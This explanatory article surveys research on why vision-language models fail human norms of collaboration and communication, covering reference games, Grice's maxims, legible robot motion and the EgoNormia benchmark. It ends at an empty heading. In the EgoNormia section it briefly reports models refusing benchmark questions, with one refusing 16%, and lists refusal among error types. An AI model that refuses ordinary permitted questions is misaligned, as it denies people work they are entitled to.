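# Why vision-language models struggle with the norms of collaboration and communication

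## What collaboration and communication norms are, and how models are tested on them

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI systems that take in text with images or video and produce text. People use them as assistants that see through a phone's camera, as guides, and as planners for robots, all of which involve working with a person. People who work together follow many norms without being told to. They signal what they are about to do, shorten their descriptions of things the other person already knows, and check that they both mean the same thing. Tests since 2025 suggest that VLMs often fail to follow these norms.

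A basket-matching game shows how people follow these norms. Two players who can communicate only by typing see pictures of the same twelve baskets, whose odd shapes have no obvious names. The director sees the baskets in a target order and describes them one by one. The matcher, who also has a few extra baskets mixed in, must put the right ones in that order. They play four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran this game with 32 human pairs, among others ("LVLM" is another name for a VLM). One pair tried several descriptions of a certain basket in the first two rounds. By the third round, they needed only the name "scary rodent", which the matcher had helped create. The pair finished all four rounds in 28 minutes with two errors, both in the first round.

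Psychologists call this kind of task a reference game. VLM researchers often use it because it lets them measure how well two partners understand each other by counting words, turns and mistakes.

### How a VLM comes to describe a picture

Most VLMs join two neural networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, so the model receives the picture and prompt as one sequence. The language model then writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation at each step.

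Developers train this combination in stages. The model first learns which words go with which sights from a very large number of captioned images. In instruction training, it then learns from examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, raters (or a model that imitates them) compare answers, and developers adjust the VLM towards the preferred ones.

In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) point out that the later stages of training mostly reward the quality of single answers. The model gets no reward for reusing a partner's word or dropping a detail the partner already has. Captions may add to the problem, since their writers never meet their readers. This explanation of why VLMs talk as they do is plausible, but only experiments that change the training can test it.

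### Norms, and Grice's account of talk

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave towards others. Researchers use the term "physical social norms" for norms that apply when people share a physical space, such as holding a door or keeping out of someone's way. EgoNormia, a test built on first-person video, sorts these norms into seven categories, one of which covers both communication and legibility.

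Legibility is how early and correctly an observer can tell what an agent intends from what it does or says. For example, someone carrying a heavy box who looks at the door before turning towards it gives a colleague time to open it. Without that look, the box would end up in the same place, but the colleague would have to guess where it was going. Roboticists have expressed legibility in formulas, as linguists have done for the effort of using words. Legibility counts as a norm because partners need to understand each other's intentions in order to help.

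For talk, the classic account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His cooperative principle, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, quote it, asks speakers to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. Listeners rely on this. If the director types "the one with a handle", the matcher infers that the other baskets have none, although the director never said so. Grice divided the principle into four maxims, and the basket game offers a way to break each of them:

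- Quality: be truthful. A matcher who types "got it" without having found the basket breaks this maxim.
- Quantity: say enough, but not too much. "The brown one" is too little when most of the baskets are brown. Zeng and colleagues give an example of too much: a model in the matcher's role kept asking for confirmation about a rabbit-shaped basket that was hard to mistake for any other.
- Relation: be relevant. The matcher asks which way the lid opens, and the director answers with the colour of the next basket.
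- Manner: be straightforward. In the same rabbit dialogue the human director had come round to the model's own phrase about the rabbit's feet, and the model then brought back the "red eyes" from an earlier round. Zeng and colleagues read this as a possible breach of Manner.

To apply the maxim of Quantity, a speaker has to keep track of what their partner knows, because the maxims do not specify how much information is enough. "Scary rodent" is enough for a partner who helped coin the phrase, but a stranger would not know what it referred to.

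### Common ground and grounding

Common ground is what partners know and know that they share. Imai and colleagues, following the psychologist Herbert Clark, define it more strictly as the propositions that all partners believe, know the others believe, and recognise as a basis for what they do next. The second condition matters in practice. If the director and the matcher have each noticed privately that one basket looks like a rat, the director still can't be sure that the matcher will understand "the rat", because neither knows that the other has noticed.

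*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists membership of the same community, a shared view of the surroundings, and the conversation so far as sources of common ground. The conversation changes with every turn, so partners have to keep this part of their common ground up to date. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, named this work grounding. Partners seek and offer evidence that they understand each other by asking, confirming, repairing, or simply carrying on. AI researchers often use the same word for a separate skill, linking words to images. A model that can point to every basket in a photograph may still do no grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense.

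Partners ground what they say only until their understanding is good enough for the purpose at hand. Zeng and colleagues illustrate how this standard varies by contrasting air traffic control, where accuracy has to be perfect, with small talk in a checkout queue. A model can therefore fail by confirming everything as well as by confirming nothing, since both ignore what the occasion requires.

### The human baseline

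A referring expression is the words a speaker uses to pick out one object among others. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes an older theory in which the speaker surveys the alternatives and finds a description that is just sufficient, such as "the small circle" when "the circle" would fit two figures. In this theory, the speaker refers alone and in one step. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs called the general view behind it a "literary model", in which people refer to things as if writing for distant readers.

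They proposed instead that the speaker and listener establish a reference together. The speaker offers a noun phrase, which the listener can accept by saying "okay" or just letting the speaker go on. If the listener hesitates, asks "which one?" or offers a better phrase, the two keep reworking the description until both accept it. Speakers design their phrases to seek acceptance, using a rising tone to ask whether the listener accepts a phrase, or giving it in instalments and waiting for a nod after each.

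To study the process, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated eight pairs of Stanford students with a screen between partners. Each student had the same twelve tangram figures, which are black silhouettes that vaguely resemble people or animals. One partner, the director, described the target order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange the figures the same way. Both could speak as much as they liked, and they did the task six times in about 25 minutes. Only 2% of placements were wrong.

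Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, with the steepest fall between the first two trials. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person who is ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth trial called it "the ice skater". The simplest exchange, in which the director offers a phrase for the figure and the matcher just accepts it, made up 18% of placements on the first trial, 55% on the second and 84% on the last.

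Descriptions might also get shorter because each placement within a trial leaves fewer figures to choose from, so later figures need fewer words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested this explanation against collaboration. If only the number of remaining figures mattered, descriptions should shrink at the same rate from the first figure to the twelfth on every trial. Instead, the drop was 4.6 words per figure on trial 1, 1.0 on trial 2 and 0.4 on trial 6, as one would expect if pairs came to rely on names they had already agreed on. The comparison is not entirely clean, because a description that is down to eight words has little room to shrink. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer (1964), whom Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, found that speakers shortened their phrases over repeated references only if the listener could talk back, which is harder to explain without collaboration.

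Sixteen undergraduates are a small sample, but later studies have found the same pattern. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, name several replications and describe a pair that used 54 words for a figure at first, then 11, and then 4. In recordings from 2001 that Wang and colleagues published, ten pairs matched baskets and dogs over an audio link without error, and their word counts fell by about half by the second round. Typing makes the task harder. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, human pairs who met online and typed to each other started at about 80% correct and rose above 90% by round 4. These scores are a fairer comparison for a model in a text chat than the near-perfect scores of people who can hear each other.

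Partners also reuse each other's words for the same object, usually in ever shorter form, which is called lexical entrainment. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), explained it by a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to name and see an object. A speaker who calls a basket a scary rodent, for example, proposes a way of seeing it, which the partner may accept or refuse. Brennan and Clark's three experiments showed that speakers with such a pact keep using it even where a simpler expression would do. A theory that speakers always pick the shortest sufficient description cannot easily explain this. Speakers also simplify their pacts over time, or abandon them when they are no longer useful.

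A test for entrainment therefore has to look at two things together. Zeng and colleagues compute the overlap between the expression for a basket in one round and the expression in the round before:

overlap in round *i* = (content words of round *i* that also occur in round *i* − 1) ÷ (all content words of round *i*)

If "brown basket like a scary rodent" becomes "scary rodent", the overlap is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. A director who repeats the same thirty-word description every time also scores 1, so high overlap resembles human behavior only when the descriptions also get shorter.

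### Knowing, doing and being understood

Following a communication norm takes at least three abilities, and a model may have one without the others. The model has to know which act the norm calls for, such as using a short name when a longer description is no longer needed. It has to perform that act on its turn, without being given a list of options. It also has to make itself understood, which in the basket game means that its partner picks the right basket.

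The third ability does not follow from the second, because communication with a partner can fail at several points. Clark and Krych (2004) describe four levels on which two people must coordinate for a question to succeed. The listener must attend to the speaker's voice and identify his words before she can understand what he means and take up the question. A short label that looks like a conceptual pact fails at the level of meaning if the partner never agreed to it.

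Different kinds of test reach different abilities:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about video, often multiple choice | Whether a model picks the act that a norm calls for | Whether the model would act that way with no options in front of it |
| Action tests | Whether a model proposes or carries out the fitting act | Whether a person nearby would have understood the act |
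| Games with human partners | Whether the pair succeeds, with how much effort, and how the person rates the model | Which ability failed; samples tend to be small |
| Self-play, in which models fill all the roles | How the models' wording and accuracy change over many cheap games | Whether a person could have followed |
| Tests on partners' knowledge | Whether a model tracks what its partner has seen or heard | Whether the model uses this when it speaks |
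| Training experiments | Whether a change in data or reward changes the behaviour | Whether the gain carries over to other tasks and partners |
| Observation of assistants in use | What happens with real users and their own goals | Why it happens |

The details of a test's design can matter as much as the kind of test. Zeng and colleagues put norms that people usually leave unstated, such as conciseness and turn-taking, into the model's prompt. Their results therefore mainly show whether the model can follow norms it is given, and are weaker evidence of whether it would have come up with them on its own.

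A model's score also depends on its role in the conversation. Wang and colleagues gave VLMs transcripts of human pairs and asked them to match the pictures, so the models were overhearers that could not ask questions. People also do worse as overhearers. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, which Wang and colleagues summarise, matchers who could speak were nearly perfect, while people who heard every word but could not join in got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening only at round 3 scored 68 to 73%. Comparing an overhearing model with the human matchers in the original conversation therefore exaggerates its deficit, and human overhearers are the better comparison.

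Results can differ even between two reference games. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners swapped the roles of director and matcher every turn. The matcher chose a tangram without any discussion, and both partners then learned whether the choice was right. Pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, as pairs of people did, but mixed pairs did poorly. In the basket game, where players kept one role throughout and could talk freely, pairs of models did not form conceptual pacts at all.

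## Theory of legible action and efficient description

In both legible movement and efficient description, one party has to infer what another has in mind, either a goal from a movement or an object from words. The formulas for both reward a clear signal and penalize the effort of producing it. They also show what goes wrong when a system misjudges the person receiving the signal.

### Predictable and legible movement

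Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable movement, which matches what observers expect once they know the goal, from legible movement, which helps observers who don't yet know the goal infer it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual low-effort handwriting, as their friends would expect, but form their letters more carefully when someone else has to read them.

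The theory starts from the idea that observers expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one to the known goal, where the cost might be the length of the path. Observers who don't know the goal can turn this reasoning round and ask how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. Dragan and Srinivasa express this as:

P(G | S→Q) = (1 ÷ Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

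- P(G | S→Q) is the probability that the observer gives to goal G after seeing the hand move from its start S to its current position Q.
- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the hand moved.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to G.
- Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

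The formula compares the cost of reaching G through Q with the cost of going there directly. The probability of G falls exponentially as the detour's extra cost grows.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and there are cups at (−1, 2) and (1, 2). The cost is path length, and the observer thinks at first that both cups are equally likely. The robot is reaching for the left cup. A quarter of the way along the straight path, the hand is at (−0.25, 0.5), which is 1.68 units from the left cup and 1.95 from the right. The movement so far has cost the same whichever cup is the goal, and both cups are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter:

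P(left) = exp(−1.68) ÷ (exp(−1.68) + exp(−1.95)) ≈ 0.57

The observer can guess only slightly better than chance. If the hand swings out to (−0.75, 0.5) instead, the distances become 1.52 and 2.30, and the observer assigns the left cup a probability of about 69%. If the hand then goes straight to the cup, its whole path is only about 8% longer than the direct one.

These percentages depend on the scale of the costs. Even when the hand reaches the left cup, this observer is only 88% sure of the goal, because the right cup is two units away. Measuring the table in smaller units would make every cost larger and the observer more certain. The scale therefore represents how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient.

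To score a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time and give more weight to early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the true goal, ξ(t) is the position of the hand at time t, and f(t) is the weight. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. Early certainty counts for more because any path makes the goal clear by the end. If the hand moves at a constant speed along each path and takes the same total time on both, the straight path in the cup example scores about 0.61 and the bent one about 0.65.

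A planner can use the score to design a movement by starting with the most efficient path and changing it step by step to raise the score. In Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, this produced exaggerated movements much like those animators use, although nobody had programmed exaggeration into the planner. Exaggeration does not always help. When three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because leaning to either side would suggest that a neighbouring object is the target.

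### The price of a word

The rational speech act framework gives a similar account of language. It turns Grice's maxims into a calculation in which a speaker weighs the chance of being understood against the effort of speaking. In a version with a fixed price per word, which *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) uses, the value of a description is:

U(u) = log L(o | u) − λ × |u|

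Here u is the description, |u| is its length in words, L(o | u) is the probability that a listener who hears u will pick the intended object o, and λ is the penalty per word. A description that is certain to succeed loses nothing on the first term, log L(o | u), because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A description that fits two objects equally well has a 50% chance of success and loses 0.69.

A speaker might choose between a 58-word description that the listener understands 99% of the time and a two-word name that the listener understands 90% of the time. With no penalty for length, the description scores higher, at −0.010 against −0.105 (the natural logs of 0.99 and 0.90). The description uses 56 more words, so the two score equally when the penalty per word is 0.095 ÷ 56, or about 0.0017. Above that, the name scores higher, so a very small penalty per word is enough to make a speaker give up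 nine percentage points of accuracy.

Speakers in this framework don't always choose the best option. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual rule, in which the probability of choosing a description is proportional to exp(α × U). A higher α makes the speaker choose the description with the higher U more consistently. If extra words carry no penalty, a speaker choosing between these two descriptions picks the long one 52% of the time when α = 1 and 87% of the time when α = 20.

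The same calculation explains how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) describes how the listener in turn reasons about the speaker. Suppose there are two brown baskets, only one of which has a handle, and the speaker can say "brown" or "handle" with equal effort. When α = 1, a speaker who means the basket with the handle will say "handle" two times out of three, because only that word identifies it. A speaker who means the plain basket can only say "brown". A listener who knows this and hears "brown" should give the plain basket a 75% chance, although the word is literally true of both. This is a numerical version of the inference that Grice described.

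Longer descriptions are not necessarily mistakes on this account. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) applies the framework to referring expressions that seem to contain too much information. In the formula above, an extra word is worth including whenever it raises the log probability of success by more than λ. A word that raises the probability from 98% to 99% is therefore worth including if λ is 0.0017, but not if λ is 0.02. However, researchers have to estimate λ and α from behaviour, so they can fit many different lengths after the fact. The framework is easier to test on how length changes when the partner or the situation changes.

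### Why the partner matters

The basic framework can't explain why pairs in the tangram and basket games shortened their descriptions. It assumes that the speaker and listener share one fixed set of word meanings, so if "the ice skater" was a poor description of a figure in the first round, it should still be poor in the sixth.

Hawkins and colleagues propose instead that speakers are uncertain about what words mean to each partner and learn from every exchange. When a partner picks the right figure after hearing a phrase, the speaker becomes more confident that this partner understands it, and a shorter version seems less likely to be misunderstood. What the speaker learns carries over to strangers only gradually, after several partners have understood the same phrase.

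In the earlier example, the two-word name worked 90% of the time with a familiar partner. If a stranger would understand it only 30% of the time, the per-word penalty above which the short name is the better choice rises more than twelvefold, from 0.0017 to about 0.021. At a penalty of 0.01 per word, a speaker should therefore use two words with the partner and 58 with the stranger.

People lengthen their descriptions for a stranger. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's 1992 study, a new listener replaced the first after six rounds. Hawkins and colleagues replotted the data and found that speakers returned to longer descriptions with the new listener, then shortened them again. Listeners failed to understand only about 2.3% of the time over the whole experiment. The figures being described were the same throughout, so the speakers had evidently changed their wording to suit what each listener knew.

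### What legible movement does for people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether movements with a better legibility score are easier for people to read. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers earned no points, and right answers earned more the earlier they came. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

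*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) studied people working alongside a real robot rather than watching one on video. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with the robot. It reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of movement: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

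In the order where the cups stood close together, people took 33% less time to identify the cup when the movement was legible than when it was predictable. Seventeen of the 18 were faster, and 12 preferred the legible robot overall. Total task time fell for 15 people, but the average difference between legible and predictable movement was not statistically significant. In the videos, some people guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which may explain why the gain was less reliable over the whole task. When the cups stood far apart, legible movement had no advantage even in identifying the cup, because the direct path was already clear enough.

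Functional movement did much worse than the other two, but the comparison was harsh because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and chose the least legible one. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them.

Participants in the study also tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable, even though it was less direct. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not have to guess a goal chose the predictable movement about 70% of the time as the better match for what they had expected. People seem to mistake a movement that helps them for one they expected, so ratings of a robot's predictability may reflect how useful its movements were.

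### Legible leaders in simulated teams

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested whether legible decisions help a team as a whole, using simulations with no human participants. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six food items on a grid, and a follower had to infer the next item from the leader's moves. Neither could collect an item alone. In one condition the leader took the most efficient route, and in the other it chose moves that distinguished its target from the alternatives.

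Over about 250 runs per grid size, teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. The teams were nearly equal on the other two (38 versus 39 steps on the 5 × 5 grid, and 54 versus 55 on the 8 × 8 grid). Followers also identified the target sooner, by half a step to one step per item on grids up to 8 × 8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones, where a leader has more room to make its direction distinctive.

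The pattern reversed when the targets could run away. Two hunters had to catch seven prey, and on a 10 × 10 grid the team with the legible leader took about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the team with the less legible leader. On the 15 × 15 and 20 × 20 grids, the two teams took about the same time. Faria and colleagues suggest that a direct chase gives the prey less time to cluster, which makes up for the leader being harder to read. In some tasks, the time signalling takes matters more than the clarity it adds.

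These followers are also easier to signal to than people, because they infer the leader's target with the same kind of Bayesian reasoning that the leader uses to choose its signals. A robot working with a person can't rely on such a close match in reasoning.

### When the model of the observer is wrong

The formula can give a motion a higher score for being exaggerated even when the exaggeration no longer makes sense to a person. In the cup example, a hand that swings out to (−3, 0.5) before turning back would raise the probability of the left cup to about 85%, but its path would be nearly two and a half times as long as the direct one. A person who saw this might well conclude that the robot was broken. The formula can't represent that conclusion because it divides the probability only among the cups.

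Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path, and call this cap a trust region. With the cap, they in effect maximise legibility minus a multiple of the cost, which has the same form as the value of a description minus a penalty per word. To find the right cap, they analysed responses from 297 people who had watched a dot move under seven different caps. Legibility improved as the cap rose to 40, but not beyond that. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right about the goal with a cap of 40 than with no exaggeration or with a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

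The cost function may also be wrong. People expected the dot and the human to reach in a straight line, but for HERB, the supposedly predictable movement matched expectations no better than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. There may be no single movement that everyone watching a given robot would expect.

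Legibility depends on where the observer stands, too. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa) notes that earlier planners assumed an observer who could see the robot's exact position at all times. A real person sees the robot from one viewpoint, and may find it hard to notice a swing towards or away from them. Legibility can also conflict with other things people want. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a scene, the legible path passed much closer to it than an observer would expect, because that signalled the right goal.

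Newer systems learn legible movement from examples, but they still need a stand-in for the observer. Many use diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a path step by step. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one with an adjustable setting that ranges from deliberately ambiguous through predictable to highly legible. At the legible end, it matched an earlier generator in simulated reaching tasks. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) instead built a system that exaggerates the robot's movement if another object lies inside an ellipse drawn around the robot's route, and otherwise takes the efficient path. This fits the tea study's finding that legible movement helps only when the scene is ambiguous.

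Both evaluations took place in simulation and scored paths partly by their distance from the wrong object. This distance is a reasonable proxy for legibility when two objects stand close together, but the experiments on trust regions show that a path can stay well away from the wrong object and still leave a person unsure what the robot is doing.

### Predictions for a system that ignores cost or misjudges its partner

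The theory makes different predictions for a system that faces no penalty for using more words and for one that has a poor model of its partner. Without a penalty, any extra detail that makes success slightly more likely is worth adding. Even once a partner understands the two-word name as often as the 58-word description, the system has no reason to choose the shorter one. Its descriptions should therefore stay long from round to round, even if it correctly tracks what its partner has learned. Researchers can test this explanation directly by adding a penalty for words during training, as *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) does.

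A system that tries to be brief but has a poor model of its partner should fail differently. It will use short names the partner never agreed to if it overestimates what the partner knows, and keep explaining things the partner already understands if it underestimates this. Replacing the partner partway through a game helps to tell the cases apart, because people go back to longer descriptions for a newcomer, while a system that doesn't distinguish between partners would carry on as before. A system that neither tries to be brief nor models its partner well should give everyone long descriptions, but so should one that only lacks the pressure to be brief, so length alone can't show whether a wordy system understands its partner.

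For movement, the prediction is the opposite. Robot planners usually penalize movement, since they look for short or smooth paths. Such a planner, without a model of an observer, will take the straight path, which left the observer in the cup example at 57%. The same assistant could therefore say too much and signal too little with its movements. To find out whether VLMs choose readable actions, tests need to have them propose or carry out an action themselves.

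## Multiple-choice tests of social norms in video

Multiple-choice tests check whether a model can pick a considerate action from a list. A model that can't is unlikely to think of one unprompted. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) uses short first-person clips that stop just before people interact, and asks VLMs what the camera wearer should do next. The best model chose both the right action and the right reason 53.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

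In one clip, the camera wearer's hiking partner has a boot stuck in the mud. The model can choose between:

- stepping into the mud to free the boot together
- keeping a distance and offering encouragement
- going to the dry ground so that the partner can use the camera wearer's body as an anchor
- stepping back and finding another route
- none of these

The right answer is to go to the dry ground. Stepping into the mud is cooperative but could leave both hikers stuck, and taking another route is safe but doesn't help the partner. The test focuses on situations like this, where norms conflict.

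### The seven categories

EgoNormia sorts physical social norms by the aim they serve. Three of the categories concern working together:

- Cooperation means working with others for a shared goal or mutual benefit, such as lifting a heavy box together.
- Coordination/proactivity means anticipating what others will do and fitting one's own actions to theirs, often by adjusting early to prevent disruption.
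- Communication/legibility means signalling intentions clearly and making one's behaviour understandable through gestures, speech or ways of moving.

Two people carrying a sofa need to cooperate by each taking an end, coordinate by slowing down together before the doorway, and communicate, as when the one in front says she is about to turn left.

The other four categories are safety, privacy, proxemics and politeness. Safety includes stress as well as injury, so a robot should not use a dangerous cutting tool near people, even if it would stop when someone touched it. Privacy covers possessions, personal information and private spaces. Proxemics is about how much personal space people expect, which depends on culture and situation. Politeness means showing respect, for example through body language or a way of speaking that suits one's role.

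An action can belong to several categories. For example, going to the dry ground counts as both cooperation and coordination. The legibility category is looser than the roboticists' measure because a model only has to recognise that a signal would be appropriate, without anyone having to interpret it.

### From video clip to question

The clips come from Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of first-person video with written narrations. Rezaei and colleagues looked for moments that involved several people, left out games, and took up to three moments from each combination of setting and verb. This gave them 4,446 moments from 1,870 videos.

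Models then wrote the options. A VLM described the scene, and a language model proposed the most fitting action. The language model also changed the description into three different situations and proposed an action for each, so most of the wrong answers would be right in another situation. For a clip of someone walking a dog beside a road, the right answer might be to lead it on a leash. The wrong answers might be to carry it, which would suit a tiny dog in a muddy field, or to let it lead, which would suit a guide dog in a crowded street. Every action came with a one-sentence justification, and the researchers added "none" as a fifth option.

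Language models filtered out actions that were harmful or impossible. A "blind" filter then removed questions whose answers were obvious without the video. Annotators watched each clip and picked the best action and justification, or wrote their own if none fitted. They also marked which of the other actions were sensible. They could not change their choice after seeing what the camera wearer did next. Two annotators had to agree on the best action, and the researchers resolved disagreements or dropped the question. After a last check for difficulty and variety, 1,853 questions from 1,077 videos remained. Three more annotators confirmed each answer in a "verified" set of 200 questions.

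Each question has three parts. The model picks the best action, then picks the justification that best supports its choice, and finally marks every action that would be sensible. The main score counts a question as correct only if both the action and the justification are right. For the sensible actions, the score is:

overlap = (actions that both the model and the annotators marked) ÷ (actions that either of them marked)

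If the annotators marked the first and third actions and the model marked the third and fourth, the overlap is 1 ÷ 3.

### Scores with and without the video

Rezaei and colleagues ran the test in three ways: with no information about the scene, with a written description of it, and with frames from the video. These are some of the main scores, in percent:

| | No scene | Written description | Video frames |
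|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8 | – | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0 | – | 50.3 |
| o4-mini | – | – | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1 | 36.5 | – |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 15.1 |
| People | – | – | 92.4 |

Always choosing the same position in the list would score 25.3%. Most models scored lower than that without the scene, so the wording of the options does not give the answers away. This is partly because the blind filter had already removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

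Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, benefited most from the written descriptions. One of them, o3-mini, did slightly better from a description than GPT-4o did from the video. Rezaei and colleagues argue that language can't fully capture things like spatial relations and visible emotions, since even the best score from descriptions was below the best from video. But another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and more careful descriptions might have included details that it left out.

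InternVL 2.5 scored no better with the video frames than with no scene, but its score doubled when it was given another model's description of the scene. The main obstacle, at least for this model, seems to have been recognizing what the images showed.

The gap between models and people depends on whether the justification is scored along with the action. Annotators chose an action and its justification together, whereas models chose them in two steps. People scored 92.4% on the action, the justification and both combined, which suggests that they also chose them together in the scored test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.4% on the action alone, 31 points below people, compared with a gap of 39 points when both had to be correct.

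The two-step format also makes the main score sensitive to how the video is given to the model. In the main test, the models received one frame per second, arranged in a single image. When Gemini 1.5 Pro received the video directly instead, its main score fell from 45.3% to 32.3%, but its score for the action fell only from 51.9% to 48.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash got more actions right with direct video (50.5% against 46.5%), although its main score fell by almost ten points. The main scores fell mostly because the models paired a right action with the right reason less often.

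The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only questions with an agreed answer. In the verified set, people score 100% by construction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 64.7%, so ambiguous questions can't be the main reason that models do worse than people.

The list of sensible actions is less informative. GPT-4o scored 59.6% on it with the video and 55.9% without any scene, while people scored 85.1%. Much of the model's score evidently came from the general plausibility of the actions rather than from the video.

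Small differences between the models' scores mean little. In an earlier version of the paper by Rezaei and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 53.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.2%. The published version reverses their order and lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 36.0% to 25.5%. Refusals also count as wrong answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 16% of the questions. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

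### Weakest on communication and legibility

On average, the eight best models scored highest on safety and coordination/proactivity and lowest on communication/legibility and politeness, with cooperation in between. The best and worst categories were about ten points apart.

The abstract of the earlier version included a warning about a "lack of collaboration and communication capability". The category scores support the claim about communication better than the one about collaboration, since coordination was one of the models' stronger categories. The published abstract omits this phrase and includes a warning about safety and privacy, although safety was also one of the stronger categories. Even in their best categories, models probably got about half the questions wrong, since the eight highest video scores average about 47%.

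Rezaei and colleagues suggest that communication and politeness are hard because the right action depends on subtle cues in body language and facial expressions. The annotators watched a moving clip, but a model sees frames taken a second apart, so it can miss a glance or a nod. Without sound, it also can't hear someone's tone of voice or an offer of help. The low legibility scores may therefore partly reflect missing evidence, and a version of the test with sound and more frames would help show how much.

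### Failures of judgement or of perception

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-4o and a Gemini 2.5 model had written for 100 representative questions. They sorted the errors into four types:

- The model misjudged which actions were sensible in the situation.
- It recognised the relevant norms but gave priority to the wrong one.
- It misperceived the scene.
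- It refused to answer.

More than 70% of the errors were failures of reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% were failures of perception. The most common type of error was misjudging what was sensible. Prioritizing the wrong norm made up a larger share of Gemini's errors than of GPT-4o's, and a still larger share of people's. Rezaei and colleagues think this suggests that more capable models struggle more with conflicts between norms. However, the share could rise simply because other types of error become rarer.

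Errors of judgement are also hard to separate from errors of perception. Rezaei and colleagues list misinterpreting the situation among the causes of bad norm reasoning, and the mistakes they illustrate are mostly of this kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro misidentified an exercise as a leg press and chose to support the person during the lift. Working from a description, o3-mini misinterpreted people moving a couch as playing and concluded that they needed no help. Both responses might have been appropriate if the models had interpreted the situations correctly.

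In another example, o3-mini chose to hold on to a railing at a viewpoint that had no railing. The prompt may have contributed. As Rezaei and colleagues reproduce it, the prompt told models not to eliminate options based only on which things were present in the scene, whereas a person would reject this option because there was no railing.

A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. The 70% figure is good evidence that the models often gave poor reasons for their choices, but weaker evidence that most of the errors would remain even with better vision.

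### Retrieving similar cases

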